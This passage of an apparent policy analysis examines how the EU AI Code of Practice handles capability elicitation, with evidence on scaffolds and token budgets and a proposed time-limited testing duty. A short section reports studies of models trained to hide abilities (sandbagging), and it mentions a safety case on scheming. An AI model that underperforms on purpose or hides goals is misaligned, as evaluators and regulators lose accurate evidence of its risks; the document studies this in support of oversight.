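Measure 10.1 requires developers to keep records that can be used to check all this later. They must record their key decisions and their reasons for relying on a particular best-practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative method, and give these records to the AI Office if it asks. They must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after releasing the model, though the Code sets no such period for the record of reasons. Measure 10.1 does not require developers to keep the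 model itself, which an investigator would need to rerun the test and measure the effort shortfall.

### Old models as reference points

Under Appendix 2.1 of the Code, a model that reached the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a "safe reference model" without having passed the full assessment. The developer must have enough information about the model and no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. Newer models must complete the full assessment first.

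A developer can then compare a new model with this reference. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher on state-of-the-art "light-weight" benchmarks, apart from minor differences that add no material risk. It also must not raise materially different risk scenarios or have known differences that would materially increase the risk. If the model passes, the developer is exempt from the requirement for outside evaluators. If it passes for every identified risk, the developer is also exempt from the six-month updates.

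This resembles the grandfathering of old power stations, but an old model can also help new ones avoid requirements. Suppose nobody ever tested a model from early 2025 with a good scaffold. A smaller model released in 2026 gets the same score on a quick test, so its developer treats it as similarly safe. The two models might respond very differently to a good scaffold, and the quick test could miss this.

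To limit the damage, the Code requires developers to include a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error and missing information. If someone later shows that the old model is dangerous, it can no longer serve as a reference, and the developer has six months to find another or to bring the newer model under the full rules. In practice, the most advanced new models can't use this route because they score far higher than anything available in July 2025, so it matters mainly for smaller and cheaper models.

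### Nobody declares the state of the art

The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation but does not name anyone to decide which methods qualify. It has no equivalent of the working groups and reference documents that serve this purpose in European pollution law. Each developer initially judges its own methods, and the AI Office can question that judgement later.

The evidence needed is equally unclear. "The forefront of relevant research" might include a single paper about one model, or only results that several teams have confirmed. It might also include a technique that one company keeps secret, although competitors would struggle to follow a standard they can't see. Best practice has the opposite weakness, since it depends on what a small group of companies accepts. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting assumed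 that the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers.

The same experts wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and continuing guidance from the AI Office. They also warned that nobody at the Office was responsible for following frontier AI development, and recommended a technical foresight unit. Regular reviews of the text would not be enough for elicitation, because a scaffold can become outdated within months. Continuing guidance would be more useful, and the Code already provides that signatories should interpret it in accordance with the Office's guidance.

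Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose key terms developers still partly define, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. She also argues that nobody compels developers to disclose them as decisions. That claim is slightly too strong for signatories, who must record their key decisions and give the record to the AI Office if it asks, though this requirement gives no one else access.

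### Attempts to fill the gap

AI Office staff and scientists at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, have suggested how to decide when a test is worth its cost. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) summarises their article, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* by Mougan, Morlock and colleagues. It adapts the three steps that European courts use to judge whether a measure is proportionate:

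1. Suitability: does the evaluation provide enough information about a specific risk?
2. Necessity: is there a less burdensome evaluation that provides comparable information?
3. Balancing: is the information worth the burden?

Suppose one elicitation method costs €10,000 and gets a model to solve 45 out of 100 hacking tasks, while another costs €200,000 and gets it to solve 46. A developer could reasonably argue that the expensive method is unnecessary. If the expensive method instead gets the model to solve 60, the two no longer provide comparable information, and the developer has to weigh the 15 extra tasks, and how dangerous they are, against the extra €190,000.

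Nobody knows how informative a method will be for a new model before running it. Results from similar models can help, and the article proposes that researchers who develop evaluations document and compare how effective and burdensome their evaluations are. With enough comparisons, the AI Office would have something like the plant data behind a BAT reference document. The article expresses personal views and does not bind the Commission, so a developer could cite it but not rely on it as official guidance.

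Another proposal, from January 2026, matches the Code's three levels to the access that outside evaluators receive. "Best practice" corresponds to black-box access, in which evaluators can use the model but see little else. This might suit a minor update or a model with low systemic risk. The "state of the art" corresponds to grey-box access, in which evaluators also receive substantial information that allows more targeted tests and better elicitation. The top level corresponds to white-box access, with comprehensive information about the model, including its inner workings.

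This makes the ladder much easier to apply, because an inspector can check what access evaluators had. But elicitation depends on more than access. An evaluator with full access and a small token budget could learn less than one with limited access and a large budget. The proposal also treats low-level access as best practice for some models, whereas Appendix 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation in every full assessment.

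The European Commission has published detailed guidance on other parts of the Code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It analyses the text's wording and purpose, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a checklist. A similar document on Appendix 3.2 could list current elicitation methods and the evidence for each, though it would need updating far more often than advice on management structures.

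The AI Office could gather that evidence from people who see several developers' methods. It has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It also sought expert input on embedded evaluations in the Commission's *Call for participants*. Hungary has proposed going further by putting European safety teams inside the leading developers, Martino Lena reports. Evaluators who had worked at several companies could tell the AI Office whether one was using noticeably weaker methods than another, if confidentiality rules allowed it.

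### What developers disclose

Under the Code, the Model Report must describe how the developer elicited the model's capabilities, how it conducted and scored its evaluations, and what resources its testers had. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples can help a reader check the elicitation by showing whether a model failed at the task itself or stopped when a software tool crashed.

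Most of this goes only to the AI Office. Developers have to publish a summary of the report only if doing so is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Competitors and outside researchers therefore can't easily find out which methods the leading companies use, which makes best practice harder to establish.

The safety policies developers do publish are often vague. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, with scores from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. These ratings cover risk management as a whole, not just elicitation. They also measure what the companies wrote, so a company might test better or worse than its policy suggests.

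GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds a similar problem in tests for biological risk. Developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate these risks and report them to the AI Office. They use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so their results are hard to compare. If one company reports that its model fell below a danger threshold and another reports that its model exceeded it, the difference may be that the second company had better testers.

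Some companies have explained publicly how their work fits the Code. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that OpenAI did so shortly before enforcement began. Such statements help a regulator hold a company to what it says about its methods, but the regulator could tell whether those methods were state of the art only by comparing them with others on the same model.

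### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these developers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, evaluate models itself under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. It can also restrict access to a model and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance (Future of Life Institute, 2025, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

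The AI Office's power to evaluate models matters most for elicitation. The office could take a model that a developer had tested, apply a published technique that the developer had skipped, and measure the difference in results. This would give it direct evidence that the developer's effort fell short, without relying on the developer's description of its own work.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. As Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the requests focused on preventing people or AI systems from stealing models. The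 Commission also wanted to know how much access outside evaluators get, how developers respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release.

Virkkunen did not mention elicitation separately, though the question about evaluators' access is relevant to it. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine the company for failing to respond.

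The Commission's tone hardened after a series of security incidents involving AI agents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response.

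Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. That capacity would be essential for a duty to elicit capabilities well, because a developer can truthfully report a low score from a weak test, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal that the test was weak.

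### American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the new Illinois law rely more on disclosure. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks and take account of recognised standards and industry best practices. It does not specify how much effort they must put into eliciting a model's capabilities. The New York law, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks, and Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028. Neither law appears to specify a level of elicitation effort.

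The European standard could still influence what developers promise in the United States. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft by an organisation that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the European Code and to a lesser extent on SB 53. A developer that publishes a single framework for Europe and California might commit itself to state-of-the-art elicitation in both. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about how a developer is following its framework, so the state could then act against a developer that broke this commitment.

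## How much later elicitation methods reveal

The right size for the safety margin in the EU Code of Practice depends on how much more capability people later get out of the same model, and how soon.

An unchanged model may score higher in a later test for any of these reasons:

- New method: someone invented a better technique after the first test.
- Unused method: a better technique already existed, but the first testers did not try it.
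- Bigger budget: the later testers used a familiar technique but let it run for longer or more often.

When later testing finds more capability than the first tests did, only a gain from a method invented since then clearly belongs to the method gap, the capability that no technique of the day would have shown. If the gain comes from a method that existed but that the first testers didn't use, it is evidence of an effort shortfall. A gain from a larger budget is evidence of an effort shortfall only if the standard required the first testers to use a budget that large.

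### An estimate from 2023

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that people apply after a model's main training. These included tools, better prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. The published results came from many different tests, so the researchers converted them into a common unit:

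compute-equivalent gain = computing power needed to train a model that gets the same score without the technique ÷ computing power used to train the model that has it

In 2021, researchers had a small version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, write 100 solutions to each of a set of math word problems. They trained a second model, a "verifier", to pick the most promising solution. With the verifier, the small version beat a large version that had no verifier and had taken about 26 times as much computing power to train, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 26.

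Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. They were cheap to add, since fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. But some were expensive to run. The verifier, for example, made each answer about 200 times as costly.

The individual figures are unreliable. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers who invent a technique tend to publish results from the tests on which it does well. The measure also becomes extremely large when extra training barely improves performance on a test. One estimate for a mathematics benchmark was 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues called some of these figures implausible. They also suspected that the gains from several techniques do not simply multiply.

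They recommended a safety buffer to allow for future techniques, but left open how quickly the techniques improve, which anyone setting the buffer most needs to know. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues later studied scaffolds using results for 18 newer models. The choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in performance at a given cost than the choice of model did, and in some cases a different scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. But they also had too little data over time to say how fast scaffolds were improving.

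### Bigger budgets

AISI's hacking exercises provide good evidence on the effect of token limits because the model and the basic method stay the same. AISI estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increases the leading models' time horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the leading models' time horizon, measured with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The sevenfold increase from the bigger budget is about 2.8 doublings, so at that pace new models would take about 13 months to gain as much as testers gained at once without inventing a new method. The comparison is rough, partly because the longest task in AISI's suite takes a human 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation.

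Newer models benefit more from large budgets. AISI found that earlier models often levelled off quickly because they lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, while recent ones could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. A limit that was generous for one model may therefore be too low for its successor.

Longer tasks also need more tokens. In hacking and software engineering, AISI found that a model uses millions of tokens on work that takes a person an hour, and billions on a week's work. One of its tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model was still making progress on these simulated attacks when it reached the limit of 100 million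 tokens.

Some evaluators now set much higher limits. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that many software benchmarks limit spending to about $1 to $10 per task. For MirrorCode, a test developed with METR in which models rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code, Epoch AI allows seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt, 200 times the limit in AISI's hacking exercises.

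Larger token budgets help much less on some tests. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

How testers divide a token budget can matter more than its size. On HealthBench, where scores from a single long attempt soon level off, splitting the same total among ten separate attempts raised the share of tasks on which a model reached the researchers' pass mark at least once from 50% to 78%. Because this required no extra tokens, the gain came from an unused method. It matters in practice only if the user can tell which of the ten answers is good.

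### Same model, different scaffold

Several groups have kept a model fixed and changed its scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* covers a benchmark in which models try to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their original code and data. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests scaffolds on long software tasks. Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks such as web research. It also quotes an earlier result by Pimpale and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* gives another SWE-bench Verified result.

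| Model and task | Set-ups compared | Result | Time between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, reproducing papers | Benchmark's own scaffold, then Claude Code | 42%, then 78% | About a week |
| Claude Opus 4.1, reproducing papers | Benchmark's own scaffold and Claude Code | Almost 10 points lower with Claude Code | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5, long software tasks | METR's simple scaffold, then Claude Code | No significant difference | Not given |
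| Claude Sonnet 3.5, software bugs | Low and high elicitation | 33% and 62.2% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.7, harder assistant tasks | Worst and best of three scaffolds | Up to 28 points apart | Same study |
| GPT-5, software bugs | Different scaffolds | Up to 11% apart | Not given |

The first result in the table shows how quickly a finding can go out of date. The benchmark's developers had published a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5. A researcher, Nicholas Carlini, then told them that the model did far better with a scaffold using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. METR had already experimented with Claude Code in April 2025, so the 36-point gain came mainly from an existing method that the developers had not used.

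The developers then found mistakes in their grading, and correcting them raised the score from 78% to 95%. So about a third of the total increase from 42% to 95% came from corrected grading rather than elicitation.

Claude Code helped only some models on some tasks. It made the older Opus 4.1 worse at reproducing papers, and it made no clear difference to Opus 4.5 on METR's software tasks, even after METR quadrupled the token budget to 32 million. A tester who tried it only on those software tasks might reasonably have stopped using it, and would then have badly underestimated Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. No single scaffold is reliably the best, so thorough elicitation means trying several on the tasks that matter.

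Starace had expected the scaffold to matter less for more capable models, but the results did not support this. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold made a difference of 6 points for GPT-5.5 but up to 28 for Claude Opus 4.7. The 28-point figure excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14. One scaffold also had different tools, so the scaffold's structure may not explain the whole difference.

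### Few clear examples of new methods

In all but one of these comparisons, nothing indicates that the better method was invented after the first test. The exception may be the result for Claude Sonnet 3.5, for which Starace gives no dates.

The review by Davidson and colleagues contains better examples. Researchers applied the verifier, a new method, to a model from the previous year, but it also needed a much bigger budget. The same is true of LATS, a 2023 scaffold that enabled GPT-3.5 to beat the more advanced GPT-4 on a set of programming problems. It used about 80 times as much computing power per problem as asking the model directly.

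A later improvement to the verifier comes closer to a pure gain from a new method. In 2023 researchers trained verifiers on human judgements of each step in a solution, whereas earlier verifiers had learned only from whether the final answer was right. This added about 8 percentage points on a mathematics test without requiring more computation to run the verifier, though people had to label about 800,000 steps. The improved verifier came about two years after the original, but one example cannot establish a general pace.

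AI models can now write new scaffolds. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had various models build scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model that averaged 48.8% on four benchmarks without one. With the best of these scaffolds, GPT-5.4-mini beat the full-sized GPT-5.4, which had no scaffold, on all four benchmarks.

Most of that large difference may not be a method gap. On one benchmark, the best AI-built scaffold did only slightly better than a human-designed one, and on some others the human design was still ahead, so a tester could have obtained much of the gain with the human design. The model that builds a scaffold can also write part of the reasoning into the scaffold's code, and then the higher score does not reflect the small model's ability alone. The experiment matters more for the speed of future discoveries, because anyone with access to a strong model can now generate and test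 new scaffolds for an older model.

A scaffold may also score higher only because it is faster. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares two scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands. With the normal time limit, OpenAI's models scored much higher with the company's own scaffold, Codex, than with a general one, Terminus-2. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the difference disappeared. An attacker with plenty of time would therefore gain little from using Codex, but without it a tester with a tight deadline might miss a good deal of what the models can do.

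### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Some researchers have tried out elicitation methods on models that they had trained to hide an ability.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that further training brought out hidden abilities, but warns that abilities may be harder to elicit from models that underperform for reasons of their own. The study covered ten models and one team of testers, too few to estimate how often such methods succeed. The testers tried several promising techniques only after learning which models were hiding abilities. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adds that hidden abilities in earlier models of this kind were so easy to elicit that success with them is weak evidence of success in harder cases.

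These experiments therefore provide no general recovery rate that regulators could use to set a safety margin, but they do support including further training among the methods a careful tester tries.

### Why published scores rarely show the cause

When a later test gets more out of a model, most published results omit the information needed to tell whether the gain came from a new method, an existing method that earlier testers hadn't used, or a bigger budget. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes an audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi of well-known papers on testing AI agents. The papers disclosed almost nothing about what the tests cost to run. Without the costs, a reader cannot tell whether a new scaffold is better or just more expensive.

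Evaluators also change several things at once. The change log for Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records a major upgrade of the scaffold, computing environment and token limits on 12 February 2026, after which scores rose significantly. The log does not separate the effects of these changes, though making them together is a sensible way to keep a benchmark current.

Later tests sometimes use a newer version of a model under the same name, so a higher score may not reflect better elicitation. In AISI's first published tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts and failed to complete a second simulation called Cooling Tower. AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which completed the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

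Even how testers connect to a model can affect the result. Epoch AI found that some model hosting companies returned empty or cut-off answers. It also mentions a developer that reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service test depending on which software interface testers used to reach its model.

### A record that would show the cause

To separate a better method from a bigger budget, testers need to run both the old and the new scaffold at both the small and the large budget. The earlier example of a model tested on 100 hacking tasks in March can be extended in this way:

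| Scaffold | 5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Available in March | 30 tasks solved | 45 tasks solved |
| Published two years later | 40 tasks solved | 70 tasks solved |

The developer's original test used the March scaffold and 5 million tokens. If the standard required 50 million tokens, then, as before, 15 of the 40 missed tasks count as an effort shortfall and 25 as a method gap. If the later scaffold had been available in March, all 40 count as an effort shortfall.

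If the standard required only 5 million tokens, the developer met it. The new scaffold alone would then have added 10 tasks, the bigger budget alone 15, and the two together 40. The remaining 15 of those 40 tasks needed both changes, so they can't be attributed to either one alone.

Testers do not need a separate run for every token budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends taking a completed run and checking what the model would have achieved if stopped earlier. One run at 50 million tokens also gives a result for 5 million. This works less well when testers tell the model how many tokens it has left, as METR and Epoch AI have done, because the model might have worked differently if told it had fewer.

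For an investigator to fill in the table years later, the developer would have to keep:

- the exact version of the model
- the tasks and the grading rules
- the code of the scaffold and the settings used to reach the model
- the full log of each run, with the tokens used at each step

The investigator would also need to know when each technique became available and to whom, which test records alone cannot show. A public, dated register of elicitation methods would help, although it would miss methods that companies keep secret.

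### How long a finding stays useful

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how fast new methods increase what people can get out of a fixed model. The available evidence suggests that findings about a model's capabilities go out of date for different reasons and at different speeds.

If testers left out a good existing method, their finding was wrong from the start, and someone may show this within days, as happened with CORE-Bench. An expiry date on the finding would not help, because the developer should have tested better.

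Testers can often tell that their budget was too small because the score is still rising when they stop. AISI points out that capabilities that are now too expensive to use become accessible as the price per token falls. Suppose an attack takes €8,000 worth of tokens and the price halves every year. After three years the attack costs €1,000, which many more people can afford. AISI is developing ways to predict results at large budgets from cheaper runs, which would let developers allow for falling prices in advance.

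New methods are the hardest to predict, so a finding needs a review date even if the testing was excellent. METR set such a time limit in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It concluded that further development would pose low risk if trends held, but it extrapolated only six months ahead and could not rule out a break in the trend, for example from an algorithmic breakthrough. This conclusion was more about future models than new ways of using an old one, but a finding about elicitation could have a similar limit.

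Six months seems a reasonable starting point for the most capable models and matches the interval in the Code of Practice, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. Even estimates of the general pace have quickly become outdated. In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time for hacking at eight months. By February it had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models it reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed faster progress than either estimate implied.

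Environmental reviews are far slower. European experts take 13 to 18 months just to get from the cut-off for evidence to a final draft on best available techniques. If time horizons kept doubling every 4.7 months, the leading models' horizon would grow about 7- to 14-fold in that time. This figure describes progress between models, so it is weak evidence of how much more people would get out of any one model. But it matters for a list of approved methods, because scaffolds and budgets that suit one generation of models can fail with the next. The whole process took nearly ten years for large combustion plants. If regulators took that long to approve elicitation methods, they would be enforcing methods chosen for models long out of use.

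## A dated elicitation duty written out and applied

An elicitation duty must specify which methods count, how much effort the testing team must put into them and how long the result remains valid if the team is to follow it and a court is to enforce it. Researchers, companies and campaigners have already proposed many parts of such a rule.

### Proposals that come close

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) came closest to writing out a dated elicitation duty. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. This template is for a developer arguing that its model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. How much elicitation the developer needs depends on the attacker, and the strictest level is state-of-the-art elicitation. At that level, testers should ideally continue until "there are no known approaches that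 will predictably yield large performance improvements". They watch leaderboards and technical forums for new methods, and independent reviewers check their report and the transcripts of individual runs.

The word "known" makes this a dated standard, because what testers know depends on when they test. But the template is a guide to making an argument, so it does not define "large" or specify what happens if the developer gets it wrong.

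*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is closer to a law. The US government would set minimum standards for developers' safety policies, and developers would have to explain why their testing techniques are sufficient. The regulator would consider industry practice but would not simply average it. It would take into account what companies had shown to be feasible, and could set the minimum higher.

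AI companies have tried time limits. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) aimed for new tests after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, with a safety buffer to cover the gap between tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for a full assessment once six months' worth of new elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no way to measure how much the methods had improved. It has since replaced that policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) relies on published risk reports.

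None of these proposals combines a reference date, an expiry date and a burden of proof in one legal duty. The clauses below illustrate such a duty. They draw on the precedents where possible, but most of their numbers are invented.

### Which methods count, and on what date

> On the day it releases a model, the developer must have a test result obtained with the methods in the pool that suit the risk. It must keep that result up to date for as long as it controls the model.

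The clause takes its reference dates from the new European product liability directive. If it used the day of the test instead, a developer could test early and release the model months later on an outdated result.

Developers need time to try a new method, so a developer could have until 30 days after release to try any method published in the 20 business days before release. The EU Code of Practice gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable testing period. A developer that publishes its model's weights should not get this extra time, because it could not take the weights back after a bad result.

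> The pool contains methods that anyone has published in an accessible form, methods the regulator has given the developer in confidence, and the developer's own private methods.

The duty covers accessible publications from anywhere, following the European Court of Justice. It excludes competitors' secret methods, as the English judge in the infected blood case suggested. The developer's own methods count even if they are secret, so it cannot use their secrecy as an excuse.

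The duty also needs a rule for untried combinations of existing methods. The simplest rule would cover a combination only if the regulator had listed it as promising. This is crude and would excuse a team that overlooked an obvious combination, but developers and claimants would both know before the test which combinations the duty covered.

> Before testing the new model, the team must try its methods on a public reference model. The team must score within 3 tasks out of 100 of the best result any evaluator has reported with the same methods and budget.

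This clause compares the team with the best evaluator, much as the US Clean Water Act compares factories with the best performer in their industry. It could instead use the average of the leading group, but that works badly with so few developers, or common practice, but outsiders can hardly see what that is. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had disclosed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described several techniques, but the entries for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all read "Not Mentioned".

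Those five companies may have done more than they disclosed, but even the three that gave details differed. OpenAI reported results for 12 attempts at some hacking challenges, while Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50 attempts in its hacking tests.

### How much effort, and how much room for error

> For each type of task, the regulator sets a minimum budget that leading developers can afford. A developer may leave out a method if its cost is out of proportion to what it is likely to reveal, but must record its reasons before testing.

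The affordability test in European pollution law likewise applies to the whole sector, and authorities must record their reasons for exceptions. With a fixed minimum, testers also know when they may stop.

> A developer may treat a model as below the dangerous level only if the model's score plus a safety margin is below that level.

The margin comes from the Code of Practice. It is needed even after a good test because attackers may try harder or have better material. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) acknowledges that others may put much more effort into elicitation than the company puts into assessing risk. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a state that fine-tunes a model on its own secret collection of software flaws. They suggest setting cautious capability thresholds to allow for this.

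A margin can also protect against ordinary mistakes. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), some of the company's evaluations in the first year of its policy lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The company thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. In a comment on the online post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a staff member corrected this, saying there had been "significant under-elicitation" but the models were so far below the thresholds that better testing was unlikely to have shown them crossing one.

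The Code's margin must also allow for improvements after the test. The model duty covers these with an expiry date instead, so that a developer doesn't count the same improvement twice. An investigator can then see whether the developer underestimated the error in its test or the pace of later progress.

### When a finding stops being valid

> The finding expires when expected improvements in elicitation would raise the score to within the safety margin of the dangerous level.

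European pollution permits also have review dates, but the interval is much longer and does not depend on how close a plant is to causing harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) supports setting a period for each case. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They recommended that reviewers ask how long such an argument remains valid and why. They also wanted Google DeepMind to specify in the argument what behaviour would invalidate it, because the company was working to improve some of the abilities the model was supposed to lack.

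> The developer must retest before it releases a materially more capable version. It must also retest within 30 days if new methods have together added 6 tasks out of 100 on a comparable model since the last test, or if someone has caused serious harm with the model.

These triggers follow the Code. European authorities likewise must reconsider a permit early if a plant's pollution is serious enough. Adding up the gains since the last test means that a series of small advances also counts.

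### Records and proof

> The developer must keep the model, the test records and its reasons for ten years, and must prove that it complied. If it cannot produce them, the regulator may presume that a proper test would have revealed the danger. Compliance does not prevent a claim for damages.

The developer bears the burden of proof, as a producer does under the development-risk defence, because the developer has most of the evidence. The presumption resembles the one that applies under the new European directive when a company fails to disclose evidence. The ten years come from the Code's rule on evaluation records, but keeping the model is an extra requirement. The Code, written by Samwald and colleagues, generally requires a developer to protect a model's weights from theft until it publishes or securely deletes them, so a model kept for investigators would need ten years of protection.

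The developer must record its reasons as well as its methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer only half marks for its approach to elicitation because the company listed techniques without showing that they matched the effort an attacker would make.

The last sentence of the clause comes from ARI's blueprint, which gives developers no immunity for passing an examination. It separates the regulator's decision about whether the testing was good enough from a court's decision about who pays for an injury.

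### A finding that lasts four months

The numbers in this example are invented. A model solves 42 out of 100 hacking tasks, and the regulator treats a score of 60 as dangerous. The safety margin is 6. Each month, better methods let people get the model to solve 3 more tasks, although the model itself does not change.

months until expiry = (dangerous level − score − margin) ÷ monthly gain

(60 − 42 − 6) ÷ 3 = 4 months

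By the end of the fourth month, the expected score is 54, and only the margin separates it from the dangerous level of 60. A developer that reported every six months would rely on the finding for two months too long, and the expected score would reach 60 as the next report came due. European factories get four years to meet new permit conditions. A developer given that long would still be relying on the finding 42 months after the expected score reached the dangerous level.

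The result is sensitive to both the margin and the rate of improvement:

| Safety margin | 1 task a month | 2 tasks a month | 3 tasks a month | 6 tasks a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 months | 7.5 months | 5 months | 2.5 months |
| 6 | 12 months | 6 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 12 | 6 months | 3 months | 2 months | 1 month |

With a margin of 6, reporting every six months is frequent enough only if elicitation methods add no more than 2 tasks a month. With a margin of 18, the developer would have to treat the model as dangerous from the start.

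Developers should not choose the rate themselves, because a developer that assumed 1 task a month instead of 3 would get a year instead of four months. The regulator could estimate the rate by regularly retesting a few old models. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) similarly suggests using past improvements in elicitation techniques to estimate what a model might eventually do. Developers that follow the Code already have to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They could make the same kind of forecast for better elicitation of their existing models.

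A developer also needs time to respond to a bad result. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which risk exceeds the acceptable level three months after someone finds a general way around a model's safeguards. The developer allows itself one month to respond, which is well within the three. In the four-month example, a retest that takes a month must begin by the end of the third month. If the result is bad, the developer has two more months before the expected score reaches 60, or only one month if methods add 6 tasks a month.

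Very short intervals between tests can make the tests worse. Anthropic once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were still improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. If the formula gives an interval of only a month, the developer would do better to add the safeguards a dangerous model would need than to test continuously.

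The formula also assumes that methods improve at a steady rate. An average of 3 tasks a month could come from one new scaffold every six months that adds 18 tasks. If that scaffold appears two weeks after the test, the score jumps from 42 to 60 in a day, but the finding doesn't expire for another three and a half months. An expiry date alone doesn't account for such a jump, so the duty also needs events that trigger a new test. Even then, the developer could take up to 30 days to retest, so it should restrict the model in the meantime if the new method looks dangerous.

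### One unused method, four verdicts

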